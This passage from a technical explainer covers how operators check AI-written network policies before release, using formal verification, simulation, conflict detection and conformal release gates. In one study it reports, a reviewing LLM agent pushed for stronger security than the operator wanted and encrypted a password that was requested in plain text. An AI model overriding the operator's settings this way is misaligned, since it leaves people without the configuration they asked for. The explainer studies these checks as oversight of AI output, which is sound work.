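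The errors that remain can be hard to spot. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested LLMs on a related logic that handles true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. The LLMs translated most requirements well but often reversed the if-then in one of them. In the sleeping-cell example, the same mistake would turn "if a cell sleeps, its neighbours must stay at or below 50%" into "if the neighbours are at or below 50%, the cell must sleep", which could switch off half the network. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found that GPT-4o mishandled timing that an aerospace requirement left implicit, writing a formula that wrongly required a certain output the instant the system entered a mode.

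*LTLGuard* (2026) restricts the LLM's output to the grammar of the logic and adds worked examples similar to the requirement to the prompt. Together, these improved accuracy, especially for weaker models, but the formulas for some ambiguous requirements still differed from the expected ones. An ambiguous sentence has more than one reasonable translation, so the operator has to choose the intended one even if the translator improves.

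### Questions back to the operator

Clemm and colleagues call this kind of exchange with the operator "one touch but not one shot".

Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built a similar system for a simulated hospital department in which robots on four lines sort surgical instruments. An LLM converts the operator's request into a structured change, which must include the operator's identity, a reason, the lines affected and the modification. The system is designed to respond with a question or a refusal if any of these is missing.

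The system then generates three candidate strategies. They may differ only in permitted settings, and must keep the operator's choice of lines, instruments and throughput limits. Each candidate runs in the twin. Software discards any that break a limit or lack complete evidence, ranks the rest by how well they meet the throughput target, and presents the best one for the operator to accept, revise or cancel. If none remain, the system reports why and requests a revision. This happened with a request for at least 120 instruments an hour on every line. For a target of 90 on one line, the system found a strategy that reached 91.6. Testing only three candidates keeps the number of simulations low, but three failures do not prove that a target is unreachable.

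Ko and Lin judged 28 cases against the behaviour they expected, and 18 met it. The system stopped seven of eight deliberately invalid inputs, but completed only three of ten strategy requests without manual correction. It answered five of nine queries properly and misclassified some of the others as requests to change production. It detected when an operator left out an identity or a reason, though empty fields are easy to detect. When a request mentioned "unicorn clamps", which don't exist, it ignored them and asked which lines the operator meant. It also accepted a throughput target for line −2, an invalid line number.

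All 12 outputs that Ko and Lin checked for format passed, but only 14 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning did. In a separate comparison, three open models each translated one request three times. All nine outputs had a valid format, but only two had the right meaning. Google's Gemma applied a target for line 1 to all four lines every time, an error that no schema check would have caught. One request is too few to rank the models.

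A plain-language restatement of the tests might have exposed the error. An operator who reads "Every line must sort at least 90 instruments an hour" can see at a glance that the system has misunderstood. The restatement has to be produced from the formal tests, preferably with fixed templates. An LLM that still has the original request in its context may simply paraphrase it, and the operator will then confirm a sentence that doesn't match the tests.

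The system could also ask the operator about a concrete case: "Cell 7 reaches 52% for two minutes at 03:10. Should the gate refuse this policy?" An operator who answers no wants a limit with some tolerance, like the five-minute version above.

### Conflicts with standing rules

Even tests that match the operator's wishes exactly can allow a policy that breaks someone else's rule. In a large network, no single operator knows all the rules. Hossain and Aljoby propose comparing each new policy with those already active and referring unresolved conflicts to the operator. Their paper is mainly a research plan, while *NetInspector* includes measurements.

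Its team built a benchmark of 2,224 synthetic cases on campus, enterprise and wide-area networks. In 437 of them a new intent violates an existing security policy, in one of six ways:

- One rule allows traffic that another denies.
- A rule for one host contradicts a rule for the host's group.
- Two rules clash but use different names for a service, such as "ssh" and "secure shell".
- Two rules require traffic to pass through incompatible sets of devices.
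- Rules with contradictory effects apply at overlapping times.
- Bandwidth demands exceed what a link can carry.

The published counts for the six types add up to 400, so 37 violations are unaccounted for.

The team first measured how well LLMs translate intents into policies, scoring each policy from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference policy. GPT-4o scored 0.13 without examples and 0.57 with relevant examples in the prompt. GPT-4.1, after further training on the task, scored 0.86 in the paper's results table but 0.67 in its text. An older neural network scored 0.60. Word overlap is a poor measure of safety because changing "allow" to "deny" alters one word but reverses the policy.

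Detecting conflicts was harder. With only a task description, GPT-4o-mini missed 32% of violations and raised false alarms on 47% of harmless cases. Adding relevant examples cut false alarms to 6% but raised missed violations to 58%. The specially trained GPT-4.1 missed 57%, although the paper's summary gives a range of 35–48% for such models. A conventional classifier did much better, missing 6% of violations and raising false alarms on 16% of harmless cases. But its combined accuracy score fell from about 0.84 to 0.56 when the team changed the mix of network services.

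*NetInspector* attributes the LLMs' misses more to a lack of facts than to bad logic. Suppose a standing rule blocks the group "dorms" and a new intent allows traffic from one address. They conflict only if the address belongs to a dormitory, and that information is in neither the rule nor the intent.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. One intent guarantees a group at least 40 megabits per second, another caps the same group at 60, and the link carries 50. The team counts the LLM's answer of "no conflict" as a failure, but the link can meet the guarantee, and traffic would never reach the cap. The reference answers therefore also depend on how the person writing them interprets the intents.

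The team's checking agent consults a live store of devices, links, group memberships, access rules and bandwidth limits. The LLM can read this store only through six fixed functions, which expand a group into its members, find the shortest path between two points, list the devices on that path, return the access rule that applies, return a bandwidth limit, and test whether two time windows overlap. The agent first looks for a contradiction in the intent's wording, then retrieves whatever facts it lacks. Software accepts the agent's verdict only after at least one lookup.

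The table gives missed violations (out of 437) and false alarms (out of 1,787 harmless cases) for three versions of the checker.

| Model | Prompt only | With raw network data | With lookup functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 missed, 57 false | 23 missed, 144 false | 19 missed, 29 false |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 missed, 5 false | 49 missed, 68 false | 53 missed, 24 false |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 missed, 11 false | 87 missed, 72 false | 66 missed, 56 false |
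| Qwen3-8B | 131 missed, 83 false | 76 missed, 135 false | 84 missed, 80 false |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 missed, 573 false | 105 missed, 154 false | 116 missed, 83 false |

For four of the five models, most of the drop in missed violations came from supplying the network data in any form. The lookup functions mainly reduced false alarms. The best version missed 4% of violations (about 3% according to the text) and the worst missed 27%. These are all small or older models, so a current one would probably miss fewer.

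To save time, the agent compares a new intent only with standing rules that mention at least one of the same entities, which removes about 90% of the comparisons. This filter is safe only if it accounts for relationships between names. For example, a rule about "dorms" and a rule about one address in the dorms share no label unless the software expands the group first. Even with the filter, checking against 100 standing rules took 22 to 107 seconds, depending on the model.

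The agent also compares rules only in pairs, so it can miss conflicts that arise only when three or more rules are combined. For example, a 100-megabit link can hold any two reservations of 40 megabits, but not three. The team acknowledges this limit and expects more misses on production networks than on the synthetic benchmark.

### When one misreading shapes both policy and tests

Suppose the operator asks for load to stay at or below 50%, and an LLM takes this to mean the average over all cells. It writes a policy that packs the night's traffic onto a few cells, and a test that checks the average. The twin correctly predicts 85% on one cell and 30% on average, so the policy passes.

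In Ko and Lin's trials, an operator asked for one line to prioritize everything except scissors. The LLM turned this into "first come, first served", the twin simulated that rule, and the report showed zero deviation from the priority rule. The strategy went no further only because it failed an unrelated throughput limit.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often tests inherit an error. They collected faulty programs written by five LLMs and had the models write tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation detected 14% of the faults, and tests from a fresh one detected 25%. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not close the gap. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice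 as many tests but still found fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

Both rates are low partly because the researchers had removed the easiest faults. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. Many others encoded the bug as correct behaviour. Both works studied computer programs, so the percentages may not carry over to network policies, but an LLM that can see its own policy while writing tests could also test for what the policy does rather than what it was meant to do.

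The easiest remedy is to generate the policy and its tests separately. Writing the tests in a fresh conversation helped, though they still missed three-quarters of the faults. A different model could write them instead, but models can share a misreading. The reversed if-then in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* appeared across models.

A person can write the tests instead. Berardi, Fontana and Martini (2025), in *Extending Test-driven development to Softwarized Networks and Intent Based Networking*, have the operator write them as logical rules about which points in the network can reach each other, while an LLM writes the configuration. (Aether roughly reverses the roles: an engineer submits the change and AI agents write the test plan.) In their example, an operator wants internet access for 50,000 people at a stadium and a ticketing system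 that staff can always reach. The rules are:

```
∀n ∈ Visitors:     n and Gateway can reach each other
∀n ∈ TicketStaff:  n and TicketServer can reach each other
∀n ∈ Visitors:     ¬(n can reach TicketServer)
```

The ban on visitors reaching the ticket server wasn't in the original request, but was added by a person who understood the situation. No rule covers the 50,000 people, because the rules test reachability and not capacity, so a configuration could pass all three tests and still fail under the load at kick-off.

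Berardi and colleagues tried three kinds of request with three GPT models, which completed between 33% and 44% of the tasks. They report that the tests gave useful feedback in nearly half the cases, but not how many bad configurations passed the tests. They also suggest that an LLM could write the tests. This would save the operator work, but the same misreading of the intent could again end up in both the configuration and its tests.

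Even less evidence supports human confirmation. In Ko and Lin's trials, all four results that reached final review passed, but the researchers played the operators and none of the four was wrong, so the trials can't show whether a reviewer would notice an error. Their later review is more informative. The researchers compared the original requests with what the system had done and overturned four of the 18 cases that an automatic script had passed. A reviewer who sees only the test results can't make that comparison.

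The last safeguard is a set of safety rules that the LLM cannot edit. OpenTwin's operator fixes the safe region in advance, with a load limit for each cell, so the policy that packed traffic onto a few cells would fail regardless of how the LLM interpreted the request. These rules limit the damage from a misreading, but they don't show that the policy does what the operator asked. Suppose engineers need cell 12 awake for maintenance at two in the morning and the LLM puts it to sleep. If the neighbouring cells can carry its traffic within their load limits, the policy could pass even though cell 12 is off when the engineers need it.

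## Comparing the predicted state with the intent

Software can run the load test for a sleeping cell as a single comparison, because the prediction and the limit are both numbers. Other intents take more work to check. "Visitors must never reach the ticket server" applies to every packet that any visitor could send, and "change nothing else" applies to every route in the network, including routes the operator doesn't know about.

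### Checking every possible packet

An engineer can send a packet from one switch to another and see whether it arrives, but one arrival is little evidence of what will happen to other packets. A packet's header, which holds its addresses and other control fields, can exceed 100 bits, and 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ different headers.

Header space analysis avoids this by working with sets of headers. It treats each device as a function that takes the set of headers arriving at the device and returns the set leaving by each exit. Software starts with all possible headers at one point in the network, applies the functions device by device, and collects the set of headers that reach the destination. If that set is empty, no packet from the starting point can get there.

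The following example extends a forwarding table from Xu, Kincaid and colleagues (2026), in *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT*. Switch A has three rules:

- Send packets for 1.0.0.0 to switch B.
- Replace the source address of packets for 1.0.0.1 with 2.0.0.0, then send them to switch C.
- Drop everything else.

Suppose B passes packets on to C unless they come from the machine 10.0.20.1, and the intent is that this machine can never reach C. Software traces all packets from 10.0.20.1, starting at A. Those for 1.0.0.0 go to B, which drops them, but those for 1.0.0.1 go straight to C, so the policy fails. An engineer who tested only 1.0.0.0 would have seen the packet blocked and might have approved the policy. A filter at C for the source 10.0.20.1 wouldn't help, because A has already replaced that address.

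NetKAT, a formal language for packet forwarding, can express the whole test as one equation:

```
(location = A) ∘ (source = 10.0.20.1) ∘ network ∘ (location = C)  =  0
```

Here ∘ means "followed by" and 0 is the empty set.

This analysis needs forwarding tables, but an AI system usually writes configurations, which routers use to exchange routes and build their tables. Batfish reads configurations from many vendors, calculates the routes the devices would exchange, and builds the forwarding tables. Engineers can then check which packets get through, or remove a link from the model and check again.

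A pass on such a test covers every packet in the model, which sampling cannot do. Batfish, like other formal models of routing, leaves out delay and congestion, but formal methods are starting to handle quantities. *Weighted NetKAT* (Suárez Acevedo et al., 2026) attaches weights to a network's behaviour, so that software can reason about measures such as cost as well as whether a packet arrives. The paper tries this on the layout of Abilene, a US research network. But the delay on a busy link depends on other users' traffic, which a fixed weight per link would not capture.

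A policy can also pass the check while doing more than the intent requires. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two configurations both satisfy an intent to block certain routes, because the test checks only that the unwanted routes are gone. One blocks routes within 10.0.0.0/16, a range of 65,536 addresses. The other blocks everything within 10.0.0.0/8, which is 256 times as large and includes legitimate internal routes.

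### Comparing the network before and after

The operator could add a test that the legitimate routes remain, but would first have to list them. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a cloud provider's global network with more than a thousand routers and about a million classes of traffic, each with its own paths. Different teams run different parts of the network, so nobody could write such a list from memory.

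They describe one change in detail. Engineers wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B. It took them four attempts over three weeks:

1. The traffic did not move, because routers in region B advertised their routes as preferred. The engineers for region A didn't know this.
2. The traffic moved, but a typing error also rerouted some unrelated traffic.
3. With the error fixed, engineers noticed that the traffic they had moved was still passing through one group of routers in region B, because of an old mistake in the link costs. The second attempt had the same fault, but they had missed it among all the other differences.
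4. The change worked.

The traffic reached region D every time, so a plain reachability test would have passed all four attempts.

The engineers found these faults by simulating the network before and after each change and reading the differences. Batfish can list these differences, as can a research tool called differential network analysis, but a person still has to judge each entry. On this network the lists had from tens to more than 10,000 entries, and an experienced engineer could check only tens a day. A list of differences also makes it hard to notice a path that should have changed but didn't.

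Xu, Yuan and colleagues built a tool called Rela that makes the judgement automatically. The engineer writes down the intended change and adds that everything else must stay the same. In simplified form, the specification for the example is:

```
traffic passing from A1 to D1:  take a path A1–A2–A3–D1
all other traffic:              preserve
```

A1, A2, A3 and D1 are groups of routers. The specification stays short because its length depends on the size of the change and not on the size of the network. Rela then checks an equation of roughly this form:

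```
old network ▷ R  =  new network
```

*R* is the intended change, and ▷ means "transformed by". The left side is the set of paths that should exist after the change, and the right side is the set that the simulator predicts. A path found only on the left is missing, and one found only on the right is unexpected. Rela reports both kinds, along with the affected traffic and the line of the specification that was violated.

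When the team ran Rela on the first attempt, it reported 15 violations of the intended change and 17 of the "preserve" line. The 17 came from simulator faults and harmless side effects, so the team added a line permitting them. On the second attempt, Rela reported violations of both original lines, which exposed the typing error and the wrong link costs at the same time and made the third attempt unnecessary. Rela passed the final version without anyone reading a list.

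According to Walker (2024), a large cloud provider now uses Rela to validate all its complex changes. Rela could fully express the intended routing in 97% of the high-risk changes that the provider reviewed over seven months. Half of them needed only the "preserve" line, because engineers were tidying up routing rules and expected no effect on traffic. Some of these cleanup changes had still altered routes in ways that could have caused an outage.

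Rela compares paths but not what happens to packets along them. An engineer can limit a Rela specification to particular addresses, but cannot describe a device that rewrites a packet's addresses or sends it through a tunnel. Relational NetKAT, a language proposed by Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, can describe both because it records a packet's header at every step. For example, to take switch B out of service, an engineer writes that every path avoiding B stays as it is and every path through B uses C instead. The relation *R* is the union of these two statements. As *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) points out, such a relation can be applied to any existing network, so an operator could reuse it when the twin takes a fresh snapshot.

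The extra detail makes Xu, Kincaid and colleagues' prototype considerably slower than Rela, though they consider it fast enough for large networks. The prototype also covers only stateless devices, which treat each packet without regard to earlier ones. This excludes the many firewalls that let a reply in only if someone inside the network made the request.

Comparing before with after is the best way to catch side effects that nobody thought to list, but it uses the old network as the standard. If a forgotten rule already exposes a server to the internet, "preserve" requires the new network to expose it too. Rela's coverage also depends on which traffic engineers give it. In this study they used flows seen in the previous hour, so a backup that runs once a month would probably have been left out. A path can also stay the same while the service on it gets worse, if traffic moved from elsewhere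 now shares its links.

### Testing load and delay

To predict congestion, software needs the amount of traffic as well as the routes. RouteNet, a learned predictor, estimates delays faster than a packet simulator can.

The delay on a path is hard to predict because it depends on how busy the path's links are, which in turn depends on all the paths that use them. RouteNet, a graph neural network, handles this by repeated updates. It keeps a list of numbers for each link and each path. In each round, it updates each path from the links along it, in order, then updates each link from the paths that cross it. After several rounds, it converts each path's numbers into a prediction, such as an average delay. The operator's software can then compare a predicted delay of, for example, 18 milliseconds with the intent's limit of 20.

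Auge and colleagues note that RouteNet needs another tool, such as Batfish, to supply the routes. If the routes are wrong, the predicted delays will be too. A bad policy can also pass a performance test. For example, a configuration that mistakenly blocks half the traffic will reduce the load on the links, so the remaining packets will arrive sooner. The operator should therefore check reachability first, or include a test of how much traffic gets through.

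*Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) objects that simulation lacks the guarantees of formal verification. Learned predictors lack them too, since each run covers only one pattern of traffic.

For sleeping cells, the comparison is simple enough to do by hand. Cells A, B and C carry loads of 20%, 30% and 40%, the limit is 50%, and an AI system proposes switching off A. As in OpenTwin's calculation, the twin moves A's traffic to B, the less busy of the two remaining cells, and increases it to allow for less efficient transmission, here by a factor of 1.2:

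```
load on B  =  30 + 1.2 × 20  =  54%
```

This is 4 points over the limit, and the policy fails. A twin that omits the factor of 1.2 predicts 30 + 20 = 50%, which is exactly at the limit, and the policy passes. The same error affects the other options:

| Cell switched off | Traffic moves to | Predicted load with the factor | Predicted load without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 54% (fail) | 50% (pass) |
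| B | A | 56% (fail) | 50% (pass) |
| C | A | 68% (fail) | 60% (fail) |

No cell can safely sleep at this hour, but the faulty twin would approve two of the three proposals. By the correct calculation, A can sleep once its load falls to about 16.7% (B's 20 spare points ÷ 1.2), provided B's load hasn't risen.

### Measuring the margin

"Pass" is the same answer whether B reaches 31% or 50%. Signal temporal logic offers a more informative result called the *robustness value*, written ρ, which measures how far a predicted state is from breaking a test. Engineers calculate it from the same formula that defines the test:

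```
ρ(L ≤ c)   at time t  =  c − L(t)
ρ(¬φ)      at time t  =  −ρ(φ)
ρ(φ ∧ ψ)   at time t  =  the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
ρ(G[a,b] φ) at time t =  the smallest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b
ρ(F[a,b] φ) at time t =  the largest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b
```

In the last three lines, "and" and "always" take the lowest value because every part must hold, while "eventually" takes the highest because one moment is enough. For "φ until ψ", software considers each moment in the interval at which ψ could take over. It finds the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to then, and keeps the largest of these results.

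A policy passes if the value is positive and fails if it is negative. In the three-cell case, the correct twin gives 50 − 54 = −4 for switching off A. The faulty twin gives 0, so the verdict depends on whether the limit is "at most 50%" or "below 50%".

Values over time work the same way. Suppose the twin predicts these loads on a cell for six successive minutes:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
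|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 44% | 48% | 54% | 52% | 47% | 43% |
| 50 − load | 6 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 3 | 7 |

If the load must always stay within 50%, the robustness is the lowest number in the bottom row, −4, and the policy fails. A more tolerant operator might require that, at every minute from 0 to 3, the load is within the limit or will be no more than two minutes later. The highest values in the four two-minute windows are 6, 2, 3 and 7. The robustness is the smallest of these, 2, so the policy passes.

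A robustness of 2 means that the policy will also pass on the real network as long as the real load differs from the predicted load by less than 2 points at every minute. A robustness of 0 therefore offers no protection against error, and a small positive value offers little. If cell A's load were 19% instead of 20%, the faulty twin would put B at 49%, for a robustness of 1. The real load would be 52.8%, over the 50% limit, because the missing factor causes an error of 3.8 points. The margin the gate should require depends on how large the twin's prediction errors tend to be.

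Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so one minute at 54% scores the same as four hours at 54%. It also mixes units when a test combines several quantities. A margin of 4 percentage points of load can't be compared with a margin of 5 decibels of signal quality, but the rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 4. Engineers can divide each margin by a typical range for that quantity, but then the result depends on the ranges they choose.

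### Looking up past outcomes

*Reimagining RAN Automation in 6G* (Habib, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses past experience to decide whether a mobile network should accept an operator's intent. The software forecasts traffic load, packet loss and power consumption for the next time step, and derives a normal range for each from earlier measurements. It writes 0 for a forecast inside its range and 1 for a forecast outside it, so 010 means that only packet loss is forecast to be abnormal.

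The software then looks up this three-digit code and the type of intent, such as "save energy", in a table of earlier results. If service quality fell the last time that combination occurred, the software rejects the intent. A separate check blocks extra capacity for a class of traffic if that class already meets its targets and another is about to dominate the network.

In simulation, the decision was right for 88.5% of more than 500 intents, and for 185 in a sample of 200 that Habib and colleagues plotted. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't separate false approvals from false rejections. If one intent in ten were harmful, a gate that approved everything would be right 90% of the time.

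A table lookup is very fast, and unlike a simulation, it doesn't require anyone to have worked out the factor of 1.2. If switching off a cell has overloaded its neighbour before, the table contains the result. But this table leaves out a lot, because its three digits allow only eight codes and a digit is 1 whether the quantity is too high or too low. An unusually busy network and an unusually quiet one can therefore share a code, even though putting cells to sleep is sensible only in the quiet one.

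The forecast also comes from past measurements rather than a what-if run, so it does not reflect the policy at all. Plans to switch off one cell or ten both count as "save energy", so they get the same answer at any given moment. The method can therefore check when to act, but it can't replace a check on the policy itself.

When a combination isn't in the table, Habib and colleagues' software accepts the intent. This is the wrong default for a safety check, because the operator knows least about combinations with no history. The software could easily send those cases to a full simulation instead and use the table to save time only on familiar ones.

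### Asking a second language model

Some intents are hard to turn into a formula or a table. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager who wants three more workstations in a laboratory where the network switch has no free ports. One LLM agent proposes plugging them into the department's router. A second agent objects that this goes against good design practice and recommends adding another switch. Both designs would pass a reachability test, because the workstations could communicate either way.

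ReGeNet takes the request, an image of the network diagram and the device configurations. The first agent edits the network description and configurations. The second compares the old and new files with the request and either approves them or explains what is wrong. The agents repeat these steps until the second one approves. The second agent infers how the network will behave from the text of the files rather than from a predicted state.

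The team tested ReGeNet on ten exercises adapted from Cisco training material, with nine versions of each diagram and five runs per version. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the results out of 100 using a marking scheme for each exercise.

| Model for both agents | Without the second agent | With the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.26 | 88.25 |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 87.62 | 87.43 |

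The gain of about one point for GPT-4.1-mini was statistically significant, and the small loss for o4-mini was not. The second agent asked for changes in about 20% of runs. With GPT-4.1-mini, the score then improved in a third of those runs, or about 7% of the total. Both models are now old. Stronger models may be better at checking, but they may also make fewer mistakes for the second agent to find.

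Zilberman and colleagues also examined 32 runs in which the second agent had apparently made the result worse. In ten of them it had found a real problem but suggested a bad remedy. In five it had objected to something that was correct. In six it had pushed for stronger security than the operator wanted. For example, one operator asked for a plain-text password and got an encrypted one, so the device wasn't set up as requested. Another eight cases were probably not the second agent's fault, because GPT-4o had marked the two versions inconsistently. A one-point gain is weak evidence when the marking is this inconsistent.

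In a pre-deployment check, the number of bad configurations the second agent approves matters more than the average score, but the team did not measure that number. They also did not load any configuration onto a device or emulator. When they compared runs of the same exercise, work approved at the first attempt scored higher than work sent back. An operator could therefore call an engineer when the second agent objects, without treating its approval as proof that the configuration works.

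The most common fault in the team's wider error analysis was an incomplete change, such as an access list that the first agent had written but never applied to an interface. Batfish should catch this reliably if it is given a test that checks whether the unwanted traffic is blocked. Zilberman and colleagues suggest a similar split for future work, in which an LLM judges whether the change matches a loosely worded request and a formal tool checks the configuration.

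### Choosing a method

The best comparison depends on what the operator has asked for:

| Example of an intent | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| No visitor can reach the ticket server | Analysis of every possible packet |
| Take switch B out of service and change nothing else | Before and after |
| Keep delay on video calls below 50 milliseconds | Simulation or a learned predictor, with a required margin |
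| Save energy whenever conditions allow | Table of past outcomes first, then a what-if run |
| Follow our usual design practice | Second LLM, then an engineer |

Many policies need more than one check. For example, taking a switch out of service moves its traffic elsewhere, so the operator should compare the paths before and after, then test the load on the new ones. It makes sense to check the paths first, because a load prediction is useless if it assumes the wrong route.

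Formal methods give the strongest results in this table, but they prove only that the intent holds if the network behaves like the model. They do not prove that the network behaves this way. Even Rela, which is completely strict about paths, gets those paths from a simulator. If the simulator ignores some routing feature and a policy changes only that feature, the simulated paths will be the same before and after the change, and the policy will pass as having no effect.

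The same is true of the three cells. In the twin without the factor of 1.2, a solver could correctly prove that switching off A never takes B above 50%, but B would still reach 54% in practice.

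## Deciding whether to release a policy when predictions are uncertain

The simplest gate releases every policy whose predicted state passes the tests. This works well as long as the twin's errors are smaller than the robustness value, which is the distance between the predicted state and the limit.

The rule works badly near a limit. Suppose a cell's load limit is 50% and the twin's past predictions for it were right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the twin now predicts 49%, there is a 31% chance that the real load will exceed 50%. If it predicts exactly 50%, the chance is 50%. Inspectors of manufactured parts have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), puts the chance of a wrong decision at up to 50% when a measured value is very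 close to the limit.

OIML adds that the overall risk depends on how many items are near the limit. A factory whose parts are nearly all well within tolerance makes few wrong decisions even with a crude gauge. AI-written policies will probably be near the limit more often. A system told to save as much energy as possible will keep putting cells to sleep until their neighbours are almost full, so many of its proposals will end up close to 50%.

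### Fixed margins

The usual remedy is a guard band, a strip just inside the limit where the gate refuses a policy even though the predicted value is acceptable. For the cell above, wider bands have these effects:

| Width of the band | Highest prediction released | Chance of overload at that prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 49% | 31% |
| 2 points | 48% | 16% |
| 4 points | 46% | 2.3% |

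The last row uses a band of two standard deviations, a common default in industry. This gate always rejects a policy with a predicted load of 48%, even though such a policy would work 84% of the time. Adjusting the band to reject fewer good policies also releases more bad ones, and vice versa, so only a more accurate twin can reduce both errors.

Whether to set the acceptance threshold above or below the actual limit depends on which error is worse. OIML gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only for readings of at least 107 km/h. They set the threshold above the limit because they would rather let a speeder go than fine an innocent driver. A network operator who fears dropped calls more than wasted electricity would instead set the threshold below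 the limit on dropped calls, and release a policy only if its predicted rate is under that lower threshold.

The percentages in the table apply to errors that average zero, follow a bell curve and keep the same spread. The guide assumes that someone has already corrected any known systematic error. In the earlier three-cell example, the twin that left out the factor of 1.2 underpredicted the load by 4 points when cell A went to sleep. A 4-point band would only offset that error, leaving no margin for random ones.

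### Letting past errors set the margin

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past errors instead of assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) starts from a version in which software measures how wrong each past prediction was and sorts the errors by size. With 99 past errors and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, it picks the 90th smallest. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the one picked. The range that extends this far on either side of the new prediction is called a *prediction set*, and the share of real outcomes that fall inside such sets is called their coverage.

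The method works for any twin and any pattern of errors, though it gives wide ranges for a poor twin. But it requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Errors from quiet weeks and errors from the night of a football match are not exchangeable, and neither are errors from before and after a new kind of policy.

The number of past errors also limits how much certainty the method can offer. With 39 past errors, the ranking has only 40 places, so the lowest miss rate the method can support is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If an operator asks for 1%, the standard formula returns an infinitely wide range, and a release gate that used it would reject every policy. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls such a range valid but of no practical use.

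Gibbs and Candès remove the need for exchangeability by widening the prediction range after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each hit. They tested this method on forecasts of share-price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version that never adjusted its range failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% coverage target.

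### OpenTwin's gate

Zhang and colleagues base OpenTwin's gate on this idea. The operator chooses a safe region and a tolerated miss rate, called the budget. The gate then works as follows.

1. Before the gate admits anything, software scores a stretch of past predictions by their weighted average percentage error, as in the drift test. It then sets a radius *q* that the right share of these scores stay within, for example 90% for a budget of 0.10.

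2. For each proposed action, the twin predicts the resulting measurements. The gate considers every outcome whose score against that prediction would be *q* or less, and releases the action only if all these outcomes are in the safe region.

3. The network runs the released action, or carries on unchanged if the gate refused everything. Software then scores the prediction for whatever actually ran. A score above *q* is a miss.

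4. The software updates the radius:

```
q  ←  max(0, q + step × (miss − budget))
```

Here *miss* is 1 when a prediction misses and 0 when it hits, and *step* controls how fast the radius moves. With a step of 0.5 and a budget of 0.10, a miss adds 0.45 percentage points to the radius and a hit subtracts 0.05. Nine hits cancel one miss, so in steady conditions the radius settles at a size where about one prediction in ten misses.

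Suppose the radius is 5% and load is the only quantity in the score. A predicted load of 46% could reach 48.3%, which is under the 50% limit, so the gate releases the action. A predicted load of 48% could reach 50.4%, so the gate blocks it. The highest prediction that passes is 50 ÷ 1.05, or about 47.6%.

Adding quantities to the score makes the gate stricter because the radius limits only their average error. If load and signal quality have equal weight, an average error of 5% could mean a 10% error in load and none in signal quality. The gate has to allow for this case, so the highest load that passes falls to about 45.5%. Operators who add measurements may find that the gate refuses more actions than they expected.

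The experiment with the cable and attenuator shows the rule on a single quantity. Zhang and colleagues fixed the radius at 11% and required a speed of at least 30 megabits per second (Mbps). The real speed could therefore be 11% below the prediction, and the gate needed

```
prediction × (1 − 0.11)  ≥  30,    so    prediction  ≥  33.7 Mbps
```

The gate approved attenuation steps from 0 to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. The team bypassed the gate to run the refused steps. The speed fell below the floor at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35. Refusing the 35-decibel step was therefore a false rejection, though the margin probably didn't cause it. The twin had underestimated the speed by roughly the radius, so its prediction was somewhere near 27 Mbps, which a gate with no margin would also have refused.

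### What the guarantee covers

Every false approval under this rule is also a miss. The gate releases an action only if every outcome within *q* of the prediction is safe, so an unsafe outcome after release must be more than *q* from the prediction. A limit on misses therefore also limits false approvals.

The limit on misses follows from the update. Suppose the score can never exceed some maximum *B*. Once the radius reaches *B*, no further misses can occur, so it can never rise above *B* + *step*. Every miss beyond the budgeted number pushes the radius up, and there is only so much room for it to rise. Over *T* decisions this gives

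```
misses / T   ≤   budget  +  (B + step) / (step × T)
```

The last term is slack, which shrinks as the number of decisions grows. With illustrative values of *B* = 100 and *step* = 0.5, it is large for a long time:

| Decisions | Slack | Limit on the miss rate with a budget of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.74 | none (above 100%) |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 10.2% |

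After 1,000 decisions, an operator who set a budget of 10% has a guarantee of only 30%. A gate that makes one decision a night would take nearly three years to reach 1,000.

A larger step reduces the slack. With a step of 5, the slack is 0.02 after 1,000 decisions, but each miss adds 4.5 points to the radius, so the gate may alternate between blocking nearly every policy and releasing too many. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) offers a version that tunes its own step, but according to Zhang and colleagues, their bound does not carry over to that version.

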